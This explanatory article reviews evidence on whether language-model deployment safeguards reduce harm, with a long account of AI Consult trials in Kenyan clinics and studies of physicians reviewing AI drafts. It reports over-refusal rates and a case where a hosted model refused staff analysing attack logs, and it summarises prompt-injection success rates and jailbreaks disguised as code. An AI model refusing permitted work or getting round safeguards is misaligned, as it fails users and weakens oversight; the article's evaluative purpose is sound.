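# Do deployment safeguards for language models reduce harm? The evidence

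## What it means for a safeguard to reduce harm

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to what people type. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many less visible services that draft letters, summarise records or answer customers' questions. Models make mistakes, and some people ask them for help with hurting others. To prevent or limit harm, companies and institutions use deployment safeguards, which are measures they apply when they put a model to use rather than during its basic training.

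One common safeguard is the review gate, where a person or a second system must check an output or action before it takes effect. A clinic might let a model draft replies to patients' messages but require a nurse to read each draft before it is sent. Another safeguard is grounding, which requires the model to answer from retrieved documents, usually with citations. An airline's chatbot can look up the current baggage rules, answer from them and link to the page they are on, so that the customer can check the answer.

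A usage policy is a set of rules on what people may use a model for, and any steps the provider or institution takes to enforce them. A school that lets pupils use a chatbot for revision but not for graded essays has a usage policy. So does a company that closes the accounts of customers who use its chatbot to write scam emails. Some policies are not enforced. The American anti-hate group ADL, which tested models that anyone can download and run, noted that developers and platforms often rely on licences or policies with no way to punish people who break them.

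A misuse filter is a program that blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous. If someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners to mix to make a poisonous gas, a filter may stop the request before the model answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one filter screens every request, a second checks the request and the answer together, and the provider suspends and then bans people who keep triggering them.

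Review gates and grounding mostly catch honest mistakes, while filters and usage policies mostly target people who misuse a model. The amount of harm prevented is what ultimately matters for all of them, but researchers seldom measure it directly.

### From safeguard to harm

A safeguard can prevent an injury or a fraud only if it operates, it changes the model's output, the changed output leads the user to act differently, and that difference in action determines whether someone is harmed.

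Suppose the model at the clinic drafts a reply that tells a patient to take twice the right dose of a painkiller. For the gate to prevent an injury, the nurse has to read the draft properly, which she may not do at the end of a long shift, and then notice the error and correct it. The patient has to be someone who would have followed the message, since some people would have gone by the packet instead. And the double dose has to be large enough to injure this particular patient. If it wasn't, the gate prevented no injury, although the clinic's records will show one more corrected draft.

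Any part of the chain can fail. Sometimes the safeguard doesn't operate at all. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) collects 18 cases, from 11 groups of software projects, in which the evidence behind a safety check could go missing before it reached the point of enforcement. At the other end of the chain, an output that looks dangerous may hurt nobody. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* points out that a safeguard has to allow or block an answer before anyone knows what the user will do with it. An explanation of a software flaw helps both the administrator who wants to fix it and the attacker who wants to exploit it, and the attacker can copy everything that makes the administrator's request look legitimate. The paper proves that when this is so, a provider cannot offer useful answers, reliable safety and open access all at once. It suggests using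 a trusted credential, which is proof about the user that an attacker would find hard to copy.

A count of blocked answers therefore mixes attackers whom the filter stopped, attackers who would have failed anyway, and professionals with good reason to ask. Other measurements have different gaps, depending on which part of the chain they cover.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
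|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Run a fixed set of prompts through the system and score the answers | Whether the safeguard operates and the output changes | Whether real requests resemble the prompts, and what users do next |
| Red-team test | Have skilled people or programs try to defeat the safeguard | Whether the output changes under attack | How skilled and persistent real attackers are, and where else they could go |
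| Simulated user | Have a model or a paid participant play the user | The output, and an imitation of the user's action | Whether people with something at stake would act the same way |
| Field study | Follow real users of a working system | The user's action, and sometimes the harm | What would have happened without the safeguard, unless there is a comparison group |
| Incident record | Collect reports of harm after the event | Harm that occurred and that somebody reported | Unreported harm, prevented harm, and the number of uses behind the reports |

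Most studies measure only the model's outputs. They use a proxy outcome, something easier to measure than harm, such as an error rate or a refusal rate. This is reasonable because serious harm is rare, it may take months to appear, and the company that runs the model often never learns of it. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with the harm it stands for.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. It concludes that benchmark scores and safety metrics can improve while the properties they are meant to measure remain uncertain. The paper connects this with Goodhart's law, an observation from economic policy that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

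A safety score alone can make a broken safeguard look effective. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested a safeguard for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. The safeguard gives an agent a forecast of what its next action would lead to, and the researchers deliberately corrupted these forecasts. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the forecast with irrelevant text raised the safety score by about 3.5 points and lowered task completion by about 10.5 points. With reversed forecasts, the agent scored 90.1 for safety and 13.7 for task completion. The most likely explanation is that an agent has few chances to do anything unsafe when it gets almost nothing done.

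### The counterfactual effect

To say that a safeguard reduces harm is to compare two situations, one of which never happens. The counterfactual effect of a safeguard is the difference between them:

counterfactual effect = expected harm without the safeguard − expected harm with it

"Expected" here means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Researchers can't observe the same users both with and without a filter at the same time, so they have to estimate what would have happened in the case they didn't observe, for example with a randomised trial.

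The share of harmful attempts that a filter blocks can overstate how much it reduces harm, because some people who are blocked get help elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 1,000 harmful attempts to get help from a model. Without a filter, all of them succeed, and 5% of successes cause harm, which makes 50 cases. The provider then adds a filter that blocks 900 of the attempts, or 90%, and lets 100 through. If 60% of the blocked attempts succeed elsewhere, that adds 540 successes, for a total of 640. At the same 5% rate, those cause 32 cases of harm. Harm has fallen by 36%, though the provider could truthfully say that its filter blocks 90% of harmful attempts.

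The gap comes from displacement, in which blocked users get the same help from another model or source. If *b* is the share of attempts that the filter blocks and *d* is the share of those that succeed elsewhere, harm falls by *b* × (1 − *d*), here 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The 5% cancels because it applies equally to both routes. With *d* at 60%, improving the filter from 90% to 99% raises the reduction only from 36% to about 40%. Halving displacement to 30% with the original filter would raise it to 63%.

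The calculation can also underestimate how much a filter reduces harm, because it assumes that help from elsewhere is just as dangerous. A filter can still reduce harm by pushing people towards a poorer source. If only 2% of successes there cause harm, the total falls to about 16 cases and the reduction is 68%.

How much displacement occurs depends on the available alternatives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the robustness of safeguards varies greatly between providers, so a person blocked by one company may succeed with another. They could also turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series of scientific reviews set up by governments, estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open-weight ones. Users can remove safeguards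 much more easily from open-weight models, and developers cannot recall the downloaded copies. A filter on a popular chatbot is most likely to permanently stop people who lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards themselves.

A provider's own logs are little help here. They show the blocked request, but not what the person did afterwards.

Clymer and colleagues offer a more careful version of the calculation, for a hypothetical developer worried about large-scale harm. They treat safeguards mainly as a way of slowing attackers down. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. Experts then estimate how a novice's chance of causing harm grows with the time they put in, and how much time novices are willing to spend. If a plan takes ten weeks with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards add six, only people prepared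 to spend sixteen weeks have the same chance of success as before, and the others give up or stop too early.

This gives three levels of risk: with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one. Suppose the expected harm is 40 cases a year with no assistant, 50 with an unprotected one, and 42 with a protected one. The safeguards prevent 8 cases a year, but the product still adds 2. Clymer and colleagues use the comparison with no assistant because they want to know whether a company can release its product without adding more than a set amount of risk. A study of the safeguard itself has to compare the protected assistant with the unprotected one.

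Their method is the clearest available way to turn a red-team result into an estimate of harm, but the estimate's reliability depends on its inputs, some of which are the judgements of surveyed experts. The developer must also assume that the red team is at least as capable and motivated as the novices it stands in for, and that its list of requests resembles what real attackers would ask. The paper illustrates the procedure but does not report a measured effect for any product on the market.

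Another problem with the "they would only go elsewhere" argument is that displacement depends partly on other providers' decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Each addition may look acceptable while the total becomes large. Similarly, if every provider reasons that its filter achieves little because the others are weak, nobody builds a good one, and displacement stays high. If competitors improved their filters, the 60% in the example could fall, and a filter that prevents 18 cases today could prevent many more.

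### Harms that safeguards cause

Expected harm with the safeguard includes any harm the safeguard itself causes, most obviously by refusing someone who needs help. A parent whose child has just swallowed cleaning fluid may use much the same words as someone planning a poisoning, and a filter that can't tell the two apart may block both.

Researchers call the wrongful refusal of safe prompts over-refusal. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) defines it as the proportion of safe prompts that a model wrongly refuses in full or in part. With a defence named Self-Defend, a version of Google's open model Gemma fully refused more than half of the safe prompts in one test set. The results varied a lot with the model and the test set, so that figure is not necessarily typical. Over-refusal is also only a proxy for harm, because most people who get an unnecessary refusal are annoyed, rephrase the question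 or look up the answer, and come to no harm.

But legitimate users vastly outnumber malicious ones on most services, so small rates of harm add up. The filter in the earlier example prevented 18 cases of harm. If the same service handles 100,000 legitimate requests and the filter wrongly refuses 1% of them, that is 1,000 refusals. If 2% of those refusals leave someone comparably worse off, the filter causes 20 cases and prevents 18. These numbers are also invented, but a study that tests a filter only on malicious requests cannot detect such a result.

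In 2026, a model's refusal hindered people who were defending themselves against an attack. According to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, an autonomous agent that OpenAI was testing appears to have broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, but it refused on safety grounds. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open model, and got the analysis they needed. This is also displacement, although the user was legitimate. An attacker with the same logs could have made the same switch, and the refusal would then have hindered the attacker about as little as it hindered the defenders.

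Safeguards can also make people less careful. By making a model's output look trustworthy, a safeguard may strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A reader may stop opening sources when every sentence has a citation, and a doctor may read notes faster knowing that a second system checks them. If the remaining errors then do more damage because people are less likely to catch them, harm can fall by less than the error rate.

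A similar pattern appeared in the experiment that gave forecasts to AI agents. In the recorded traces, some models identified a risk when they had no forecast, but when they were given one, they used it to confirm an action they had already prepared. These were a few qualitative examples from software, so they don't prove anything about doctors.

Reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a system that passes some of an agent's actions to a human reviewer whose attention wears out. At all three levels of reviewer capacity tested, the safest policy was to send the reviewer fewer than all of the actions, because sending all of them let more dangerous actions through. The reviewer was modelled mathematically, so the size of the effect in a real office is an open question. The direction is plausible, though, and it means that an institution can make review less effective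 by sending the reviewer every action.

### What researchers know about real-world effects

The International AI Safety Report series gives the broadest assessment of the evidence, and it finds that whether safeguards reduce harm is mostly unknown. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) states in its foreword that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms", and that effectiveness varies over time and between applications. The update describes real progress in training and monitoring, but also "important evidence gaps" about how well safeguards work in the real world. These gaps exist partly because companies develop and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data before the system changes again.

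The best-known number in the update concerns prompt injection, the use of specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. Skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. The figures came from developers and covered major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the success rate fell slowly over that period. If each try were independent of the others, a success rate of about 7% per try would let half of the attackers through within ten tries. So a safeguard could block 93% of attempts and still fail against half of the people who try ten times. (The example of 1,000 attempts avoids this problem by counting each blocked attempt once.) All of these numbers measure successful bypasses, and they don't show how many would have led to harm.

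Bengio and colleagues see layering as a partial answer, where a developer combines safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards so that one can catch what another misses. The benefit depends on the safeguards missing different attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they both miss the same attacks.

The full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), followed in February 2026 but did not remove the uncertainty. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. It states that the existence of effective technical safeguards "does not, on its own, ensure safety", because developers adopt and implement them unevenly. The effect of safeguards also becomes harder to predict once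 models interact with other models, tools and people. The report also covers measures that make society more resilient, including keeping a human in the loop, and finds little concrete evidence on how well most of them work with AI. The report does not find that safeguards fail, but a confident claim in either direction needs evidence that the reviewers did not find in a very wide reading of the literature.

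Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that better safeguard scores do not establish that a deployed system is safer. A score measures one component under test conditions, but real users encounter that component together with the provider's other protections, the software that connects them and any alternatives that are easy to reach. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about models themselves in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. Influential benchmarks score a model's outputs under fixed inputs, and in their view such scores alone cannot show how well aligned a model will be in deployment.

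Two experiments support this argument. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested assistants for biology, a field where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Two set-ups with added safety controllers appeared to be good at separating hazardous requests from legitimate ones. But the model provider's own block accounted for 55.3 points of the improvement, while one added controller reduced it by 4.3 points and the other had no effect. A buyer who tested only the whole system would have wrongly credited the controller with the improvement. The apparent separation also hid how many legitimate requests the set-ups might be blocking. The upper confidence bounds for the share of comparable legitimate requests blocked were 51.8% and 40.9%, far over the study's limit of 20%.

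The second experiment measured the effect of giving a defence information it would never have in practice. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined a defence against attackers who disguise a harmful request, for instance as computer code. The defence's internal check read the undisguised request in one version of the test and only what the attacker had sent in the other, as it would have to in a real product. For one combination of model and attack, the defence cut the attack success rate by 63 percentage points when the check read the undisguised request, but by only 3 under realistic conditions. Of the seven combinations tested both ways, four showed no significant benefit under realistic conditions. Seven is a small sample, and the study does not estimate how inflated such results are in general.

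Test scores can also make safeguards look worse than they are. Many studies of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, attack a model without the filters that a company would put around it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) included filters and found that nearly every technique tested could be detected by at least one of them. Earlier work may therefore have overestimated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice. Counting detection by any one filter is a generous standard, however, because an attacker only has to get past the filters that a particular provider has installed.

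## An AI checker in Kenyan clinics

One of the first randomised trials to measure how a language-model safeguard affects patients took place in 2025 at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The network records more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has three years of medical training and a supervised internship, and diagnoses and prescribes independently.

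Penda's AI Consult checks the officers' work as they fill in the electronic record. Each time an officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means there are no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

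Michigan Public's NPR story *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She then got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an unusual sound through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the alert, she would have sent him home.

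Here the model reviews the clinician's notes, whereas in the clinic imagined earlier a nurse checked the model's drafts. The safeguard on the model is the clinician's freedom to reject its advice. This arrangement can fail if a clinician ignores a good warning or follows a bad one.

Both happened with the first version of AI Consult, which officers opened by clicking a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from mid-2024. They found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and officers had at least partly adopted 67 of those (58%). The physicians also found safety concerns in 547 of the officers' original notes. The model's advice led officers to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of these (22%).

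The contrast probably makes the officers look more gullible than they were. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who does nothing counts as having adopted such advice, whereas correcting an error takes effort. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

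### Fewer errors in the notes

In January 2025 Penda introduced the automatic version with coloured alerts. It gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics and compared their work with the other officers' work until mid-April. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which cover 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

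In the main period, from March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The 95% confidence intervals, or the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data, were 7% to 24% for diagnostic errors and 7% to 18% for treatment errors. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits.

During the first month the tool had achieved much less, because officers often left red alerts unresolved. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the final alert in at least one category was still red. It could compare both groups because the software also ran silently for officers without the tool, logging the alerts they would have received. At the start the share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts was changing very little.

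Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound and worked to get officers to act on them. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds because slow advice was arriving after the officer had moved on. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so coaches taught them to write during the visit. A colleague in each clinic promoted the tool, and officers received their rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

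The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 13% afterwards. Engineers were also still improving the software in that first month, so the larger reduction afterwards can't all be attributed to the coaching. But a clinic that only installs the tool would probably see a reduction closer to the first month's.

These reductions are in errors that physicians could find in written notes, which is a proxy outcome. The tool prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with it and 490 without it. A visit may therefore get a better rating because the officer recorded it better. Physicians also disagreed a lot about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect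 agreement.

Korom and colleagues also had models rate the notes. With GPT-4.1 as the rater, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%. They suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, because officers had revised the notes to satisfy one OpenAI model and another then rated them. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters.

When Penda's staff phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those seen with the tool and 4.3% of those seen without it said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain this difference, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

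Not every treatment error seems to harm the patient. The reported reductions imply that physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet fewer than one patient in twenty said they were still unwell. Many patients evidently recover despite the error, or the error affects them only later. Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

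Penda's safety reports come closest to showing serious harm, though there were only 12. In one, an infant with a fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. The visit was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version logged red alerts that the officer could not see. Reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable, but they could not know whether acting on the alerts would have saved either patient.

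### The randomised trial

In a second study, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured what happened to patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

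The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

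Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of failures divided by non-failures, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The best estimate was that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the data were compatible with effects from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

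The researchers randomised officers because randomising patients would have meant that each officer had the tool for some patients and not for others. An officer who learned from an alert could then apply the lesson to an unassisted patient, and the comparison would miss part of the benefit. The 2025 study suggests that officers do learn from the alerts. Over its eleven weeks, the share of visits in which an officer's first attempt drew a red alert fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and hardly changed without it.

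Some learning could still spread between the groups, because officers in both worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. A software error also briefly gave AI Consult to some officers who were meant to work without it, and Penda's staff had had access to the older version since early 2024. All of this would tend to make a real benefit look smaller.

### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

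Treatment failed for more patients with the tool than without it, but the adjusted estimate favours the tool. The most likely explanation is that the two groups of officers were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where officers with the tool saw most of the patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

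An example with invented numbers shows how far this can go:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 150 of 3,000 (5%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 3,000 (2%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 120 of 4,000 (3%) | 160 of 4,000 (4%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by one percentage point at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool than without it because three-quarters of the patients in the tool group came from the clinic with the higher failure rate.

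The trial's statistical model accounts for this by allowing each clinic and officer a different underlying failure rate. The odds ratio is about 1.08 in the raw data and 0.77 after adjustment. The researchers used adjustment in their main analysis, so it was not an attempt to rescue a disappointing result. Still, the model was fitted to fewer than 200 failures, spread across 103 officers and 16 clinics, and the estimate deserves less confidence because adjustment reversed its direction.

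The statistical model's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because a model of this kind pulls the uncertain result from each small clinic towards the overall average.

Michigan Public reported that treatment failures had decreased by 23% and that the decrease was not statistically significant. It did not say that the group with the tool had the higher failure rate.

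### What officers did with red alerts

As part of the trial, a panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 model outputs that had come with red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 in the worst category.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision justified in only 284 cases (28%). A flow diagram in the trial paper shows that the main complaint was that officers had done too little. The panel objected to 487 of the 573 decisions to follow the advice partly, 214 of the 232 to reject it and 15 of the 195 to follow it fully.

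Officers showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. According to the same diagram, they rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe outputs (40%) and 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). But they at least partly followed the other 25 unsafe outputs (about 60%), almost the same share as with the old button-operated version. This fits experiments in which wrong AI advice misled doctors. The officers' review was a weak safeguard, because it let most unsafe outputs through and rejected about twelve safe ones for every unsafe one.

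The panel may have judged the officers too harshly, because it worked from records, while the officers saw the patients and may have known things that weren't in the notes. The alerts could also be wrong about local practice or overlook information in the notes. One officer told Korom and colleagues that the tool raised red alerts over injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

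A review of red alerts can't reveal problems the model missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the model's final treatment rating was green. A green tick may also encourage automation bias in such visits, but neither study measured this.

### What the null result means

The trial's result is consistent with AI Consult having no effect on patients. The raw failure rates were nearly equal, and the confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. In the group without the tool, 17 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 14 in the group with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

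A small benefit would fit the data at least as well. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, as they had assumed, and the results rule out a halving. The adjusted risk difference was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If five per 1,000 held across Penda's roughly 400,000 annual visits, the tool would prevent about 2,000 treatment failures a year. The model costs about four US cents per patient, so even a much smaller benefit could be worth having.

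There are good reasons to expect a small effect. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston pointed out that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement than at a weaker clinic. The trial also added no incentives to follow the tool's advice, though the best results in the 2025 study came only after an intensive campaign.

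The more troubling possibility is that the tool improves notes without improving care. Physicians in the trial rated 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. But the researchers found no improvement in specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment or whether officers started treating newly found high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small. The antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients, so the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement.

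A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading more directly. Community health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, read a model's feedback and then revised the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and were pleased with the advice. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement.

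The results for laboratory tests were similar. With the model's help, the workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they were no better at testing the people who turned out to be ill. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and they chose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

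The Nigerian tool was a prototype, its users had less clinical authority than Penda's officers, and their plans never affected anyone's treatment. Abaluck and colleagues therefore can't settle what happened in Kenya, but they do show that reviewers reading notes can see an improvement that a physician who knows the patient does not. Both Penda studies got their most favourable results from reviewers reading notes.

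The checker is somewhat more likely to have had a small benefit than none, because the adjusted estimate is in that direction and some of the errors officers corrected were real, like the missed heart defect. The benefit is probably much smaller than the improvement in the notes suggests.

Simulations by two outside academics indicated that a far larger trial, with more than 100,000 patients, would be needed to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR the number was about 139,000. Enrolling that many patients at the Kenyan trial's rate would take more than three years, and by then the model being tested would be long out of date. The trial's organisers considered extending it but decided against it.

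## People reviewing flawed AI output

In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers at least partly followed about 60% of the AI checker's unsafe advice. Lawyers have made a similar mistake by filing court papers without checking the citations a model gave them. Human review depends on people checking effectively and consistently, an assumption that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says "does not always hold true".

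### How many errors get through

The number of errors that pass a gate depends on how many the model produces and how many of those the reviewer misses:

errors that get through = drafts × share of drafts with an error × share of errors missed

If a model drafts 1,000 replies to patients, 5% contain a serious error, and reviewers miss 70% of those, then reviewers stop 15 of the 50 flawed replies and 35 reach patients. The 5% is plausible, since Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported in 2024 that 7% of the replies GPT-4 drafted in one study would have been unsafe if sent unedited.

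This gate reduces errors by 30%, but wider use of the model can cancel the gain. If the clinic feels reassured by the gate and lets the model draft about 1,430 replies, 50 errors reach patients, the same number as from 1,000 unreviewed drafts. At 2,000 drafts, 70 errors reach patients. If reviewers miss a share *m* of the errors, the gain is gone once use grows by a factor of 1/*m*, which is tenfold when they miss 10%.

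The extra drafts replace replies that staff would have written themselves. If staff make a serious error in 2% of their own replies, moving another 1,000 replies to the model and its gate raises serious errors from 20 to 35, but if they make one in 5%, it lowers them from 50 to 35. Judging whether wider use is harmful therefore requires knowing how often staff make serious errors when they write replies unaided.

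Reviewers may also relax and miss a larger share of errors as a model improves, because they rarely find anything wrong. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 2.5% and reviewers who used to miss 70% of errors now miss 90%. About 23 errors get through instead of 35, so the clinic still gains. Inattention does much more harm when reviewers had been catching most errors. If they had missed only 10% before, the number getting through would rise from 5 to about 23.

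### Physicians checking drafted messages

Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study for clinicians, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one fixed all four.

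The medical reference service Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with each error. In roughly three in ten reviews, then, the physician must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that judged physician review by counting edited drafts would therefore overestimate how well it worked.

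Of the 20 physicians surveyed, 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% that they were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate, so at least four found the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate. These opinions are poor evidence of safety, because a reviewer who misses an error usually has no way of finding out. In a real clinic, the physician would learn of the error only if the patient wrote back or came to harm, and might not learn of it even then.

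The study was small and took place within one hospital system, and no real patient depended on the replies. The miss rate in ordinary work could be lower, because physicians know many of their patients and may notice a mistake that looks harmless on paper. It could also be higher, because more than a fifth of the study's drafts contained an error, and reviewers have less reason to stay alert when they find an error in only one of every 20 drafts.

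Real clinicians also discard most drafts. In an earlier study by Garcia and colleagues, described in Physician's Weekly, 162 clinicians could use AI drafts when answering patients' messages, and on average they used 20% of them. If clinicians mainly discard the bad drafts, they are filtering out errors before they edit anything. If they discard drafts for reasons of style or habit, fewer drafts enter the formula but the share with an error stays the same.

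Careful review takes time, and much of the reason for using a model was to save time. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians at a rural health system. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing the drafts than they would spend writing their own. A busy physician can save time by reading the drafts less carefully, but that makes the review a weaker safeguard.

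### Automation bias or wrong information?

Researchers often explain missed errors by automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The review's main experimental evidence is a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, but by less, from 82% to 46%.

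In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. One randomly chosen group received unaltered recommendations. The other group received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

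Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The score covered the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

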